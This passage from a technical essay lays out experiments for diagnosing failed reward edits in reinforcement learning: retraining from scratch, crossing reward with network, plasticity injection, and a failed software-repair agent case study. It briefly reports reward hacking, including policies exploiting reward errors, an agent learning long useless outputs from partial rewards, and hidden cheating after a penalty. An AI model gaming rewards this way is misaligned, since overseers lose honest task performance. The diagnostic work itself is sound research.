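A fresh network trained on the new reward starts without anything the old one had learned. Researchers have mostly used this test to check reward functions. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that a network learns by comparing pairs of short recordings of a policy that trains alongside it. They then froze the reward network and trained new policies on it from random starting weights.

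On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. At each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. They suspect that the longer-trained policies supplied mostly recordings of good running, so the reward network learned little about how an untrained policy should improve.

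Their second experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner one. They computed the best policy for each learned reward, with a small bonus for randomness, instead of training new policies. Some of these policies earned almost no true reward. The original policies had rarely visited the outer room, so the reward network's errors there had not been corrected, and it gave some of that room's squares very high scores. Averaging five reward networks reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

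In the grid, the computed policy was optimal for the learned reward, so the specification was at fault even though the original policy behaved well. On HalfCheetah, however, the reward may have had a good optimum that a policy trained from scratch couldn't reach. So a failure by a newly initialised network doesn't show that the reward favours the wrong behaviour. McKinney and colleagues used simple environments and simulated comparisons, and the effect of longer training didn't appear in the grid.

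*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) ran the same test on corrected rewards. Its method trains a policy on a hand-written reward, compares the policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward where it was too high. It then repeats the process with the corrected reward. In the experiments, simulated judges compared the policies using the true reward.

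Training new policies from scratch on the final rewards for traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, with three seeds each, produced nearly optimal policies for all three. With further training, the traffic and pandemic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. One explanation is that the corrected insulin reward still had an error that the policy learned to exploit only after more training.

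Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. This is sensible when the goal is a working policy, but it could hide the remaining fault. For diagnosis, the designer should also train for longer and, where a true reward exists, train another policy on it for the same length of time to check whether the learner itself becomes unstable.

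### Crossing the reward with the network

If a fresh network trained on the new reward avoids the flowers, that doesn't prove the edit helped, because a fresh network might have avoided them under the old reward too. A two-by-two design addresses this by training a continued network and a fresh network under each reward. Both continued networks train for the same extra time, and both fresh networks train for as long as the original did. Here are three possible sets of results, with made-up rates of crossing the flower bed.

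| Continued, old reward | Continued, new reward | Fresh, old reward | Fresh, new reward | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 3% | the new reward works, but something in the old network blocks it |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | the fault is in the specification, or in something both networks share, such as their input or way of exploring |
| 99% | 99% | 4% | 3% | the behaviour comes from the old network's history, and the edit has done nothing |

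A designer who ran only the two arms with the new reward would see the same pattern in the first and third rows, and would wrongly attribute the pattern to the edit in the third. The rows differ in the edit's effect on a fresh network minus its effect on the continued one, which is −95 − 0 = −95 points in the first row and −1 in the third.

This difference combines four rates, so its variance is twice that of a difference between two rates. If the spread between seeds is 5 points, detecting a 20-point difference takes two or three seeds per arm, but detecting a 5-point difference takes about 31.

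Thomas and colleagues deliberately put faults into reinforcement learning programs to see whether tests would detect them. For each seed, they trained a normal agent and a faulty one on the same sequence of starting conditions, which makes the two easier to compare. This pairing is also useful for testing a reward edit, but two of their rules would not suit that purpose. They ignored pairs in which the altered agent did better, and they tested each pair separately for a significant difference, although two agents trained on the same reward can also differ significantly. A designer should keep every pair and look at the average difference across seeds.

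Luo and colleagues published something close to a two-by-two experiment crossing reward with starting policy. They trained from two starting policies, comparing Robometer's reward with the simulator's record of completion for each. Robometer's reward led to more wrong-drawer failures from both, by 9.2 and 5.3 points, which suggests that the reward is the cause. But neither starting policy was a fresh network, and the second study used a different drawer layout.

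### Two changes that look like one

Like a full reset, a fresh network restores both the capacity to learn and the variety of actions, so the first row of the two-by-two table can't tell a rigid network from a policy that had stopped exploring. Plasticity injection, a technique for restoring a network's ability to learn, changes only the capacity. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives its formula:

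output = h(z) + h₁(z) − h₂(z)

Here z is the set of features the network computes from its input, h is the old final part of the network, and h₁ and h₂ are new parts that start with the same random weights. The new parts cancel at first, so the behaviour doesn't change. Training then updates h₁ and keeps h and h₂ fixed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) recommends taking a saved copy of a stalled agent, injecting plasticity, and comparing its learning curve with that of an untreated copy. The treated agent escaped a plateau on the Atari game Phoenix but not on Assault, where the paper attributes the plateau to poor exploration. A direct test like this is worth running because indirect signs such as inactive units may not predict how well a network will learn, as *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) also warns.

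The designer can combine this with a treatment that changes only exploration, such as more action noise or the forced moves from step 3.

| | Exploration as before | Exploration restored |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | the stalled run | more noise or forced moves |
| Renewed capacity | plasticity injection | fresh network |

If the agent succeeds only in the bottom-right cell, it may need both changes. The old network's features may instead be the obstacle, since injection leaves them in place.

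Raising the penalty's weight also changes two things at once, because it can distort how the agent learns everything else. Suppose the robot crosses the bed on 85% of deliveries, stands still on 10%, and takes the detour on 5%. At a penalty of 3, the average return is 4.9, so standing still, which earns nothing, is worse than average and becomes rarer. At a penalty of 30, crossing returns −18.9 and the average falls to −15.7, which makes standing still 15.7 better than average and the detour 22.3 better. The push on each choice is its probability times its advantage, so standing still gets a stronger push (1.6) than the detour (1.1), even though the detour has the higher return.

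The robot may then stop trampling the flowers because it has stopped delivering parcels. A designer who measured only trampling would conclude that the old penalty was too small, although the optimal policy takes the detour under both the old and the new penalty. The experiment therefore also needs to measure performance on the main task, independently of the reward, and to check whether another unwanted behaviour has replaced the penalised one. Ward and colleagues, for example, found undetected cheating after penalising the detectable kind.

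### Steps 6 and 7: imitation and unfamiliar situations

To find out whether the network can produce the wanted behaviour, the designer trains a copy of it to imitate examples of that behaviour and tests the copy on new situations. If the copy fails despite plenty of good examples, the network may be too small or its input may lack the necessary information. If it succeeds, neither is the obstacle.

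The designer can then continue training the successful copy on the new reward. If the wanted behaviour persists, the reward supports it, and the original policy probably failed because it never found the behaviour or changed too slowly. If the copy drifts back to the old behaviour, the reward may score that behaviour higher, and the designer should return to step 2. A few updates are weak evidence either way, because a reward that scores the two behaviours equally would also leave the copy's behaviour unchanged for a while.

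Once a policy seems fixed, the final step is to test it in situations that didn't occur in training, especially ones where the intended goal and a plausible substitute call for different actions. Those actions should differ only because the goals differ, as when the coin at the end of a level is moved elsewhere. Success is evidence against only the substitutes that the designer thought to test.

| Step and result | Diagnosis | Still possible after the opposite result | Basis |
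|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The score is wrong, or an easy reward changes nothing | fault in the code | everything else | fault catalogues; the easy-reward trial is reasoning |
| 2. The unwanted behaviour scores at least as high, or replaces something worse | specification fault | any learning fault, or an exploit nobody scored | nine studies by Luo and colleagues; exact solutions on small grids |
| 3. Forced examples work, but only with the new reward | the policy never tried the behaviour | cancelled signal, short training, rigid network, poor features | published trials of adding examples; the control is reasoning |
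| 4. Longer training works | too little training | all of the above, including an even slower policy | published for changed rewards and for retraining |
| 5. A fresh network responds to the edit and the continued one doesn't | settled policy or lost plasticity | specification fault, poor exploration or poor input | retraining tests on learned rewards; the full two-by-two is reasoning |
| 6. The network can't imitate the behaviour | network or input too limited | exploration, or a reward that doesn't hold the behaviour in place | reasoning |
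| 7. The behaviour returns in new situations | the policy learned a substitute | substitutes that nobody tested | published for games and mazes |

No published study appears to have taken one stalled reward edit through all seven steps.

### A software-repair agent that became stable but didn't learn

Verma's account of a failed project shows how much remains uncertain without the later steps. A 14-billion-parameter model practised fixing about 280 real software bugs by typing commands in a sealed environment. At first it earned a reward only when the software's tests passed.

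| Run | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary GRPO | variety collapsed within 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens |
| 2 | a safeguard against losing variety, and a small drift penalty | the run survived, with variety going up and down |
| 3 | stronger versions of both, and a new learning rate | stable variety, but falling reward |
| 4 | a different way of averaging the loss, and partial rewards | first stable reward signal, then overfitting |
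| 5 | more bugs, and a constant learning rate | collapse at steps 18 to 22 |
| 6 | a lower, gradually falling learning rate, a stronger safeguard and drift penalty, and a ten-turn limit | stable to step 146, with no more bugs fixed |

Most of the runs changed several things at once, although Verma describes the method as changing one thing at a time and concedes that the second run was a bundle of fixes. The table therefore can't show which of those changes mattered. It does show that training was stable in the final run but the model learned nothing useful. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, and the highest scores came from the same bugs as before.

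Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. If every bug had that chance, 66% of groups of eight attempts would contain no pass. The passes seem to have come from a few bugs, so the true share of groups without a pass would be higher. The partial rewards gave these groups some variation to learn from, but they were for long outputs, many commands and large edits, so the model learned to produce those rather than fixes.

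Verma concludes that a model of this size can't solve enough of these bugs for a reward based on passing tests to teach it. This is plausible, but the six runs don't distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that rarely finds a solution by chance. Step 2 would have taken very little work. Scoring the human fix for a few bugs against a long, busy but useless attempt would have shown whether the partial rewards added up to more than the reward for a real repair. In step 6, the designer would train the model on worked repairs and test it on other bugs.

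Verma proposes combining exposure with imitation. A stronger model scores each word that a smaller model writes, and the smaller model learns to match the stronger model's probabilities, so it can learn even from failed attempts. Verma tested this only on school mathematics problems that the smaller model could mostly solve already. Accuracy rose by about one point, which could be chance. It is unknown whether the method would have worked for the software agent.

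### When full retraining costs too much

A fresh run is impractical for a large language model, and even continued training can be expensive. If the training uses a drift penalty, the designer can estimate its best policy by reweighting answers from the starting model:

predicted behaviour rate = Σ bᵢ·e^(rᵢ/β) / Σ e^(rᵢ/β)

Here rᵢ is the full reward for answer i, and bᵢ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The formula applies the odds rule from the earlier flattery example to real answers, which may also differ in ways other than the behaviour. If it predicts that the behaviour will persist, the designer can reject the edit without training on it. If the behaviour persists after training even though the formula predicted it would nearly disappear, that is a learning fault.

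A prediction that a common behaviour will disappear depends mostly on the few saved answers that lack the behaviour, and the method fails if there are none. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same formula to explain why training on human ratings can increase flattery. That work confirmed the direction of the effect with another method that needs no training, drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

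Training a smaller model is another substitute that takes less compute. A reward that scores the wrong behaviour higher than the intended one will usually do so at any model size, so a specification fault should show up in a small model that can produce both behaviours. Faults in exploration or plasticity may not carry over, because they depend on the particular network and its training history. If the small model stops producing the wrong behaviour, the designer still has to explain why the large one didn't.

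With saved checkpoints, the designer can run a version of the fresh-network test that needs less training, by taking copies of the old run from several points and continuing each briefly on the new reward. If the early copies respond and the late ones don't, the obstacle developed in between. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* similarly dates the loss of plasticity by injecting at different times, and places it at around 25 million frames in Phoenix. Checkpoints alone don't show whether the policy had settled or lost plasticity. Injecting plasticity into the first copy that fails to respond is a reasonable next test, and it needs only one more short run.
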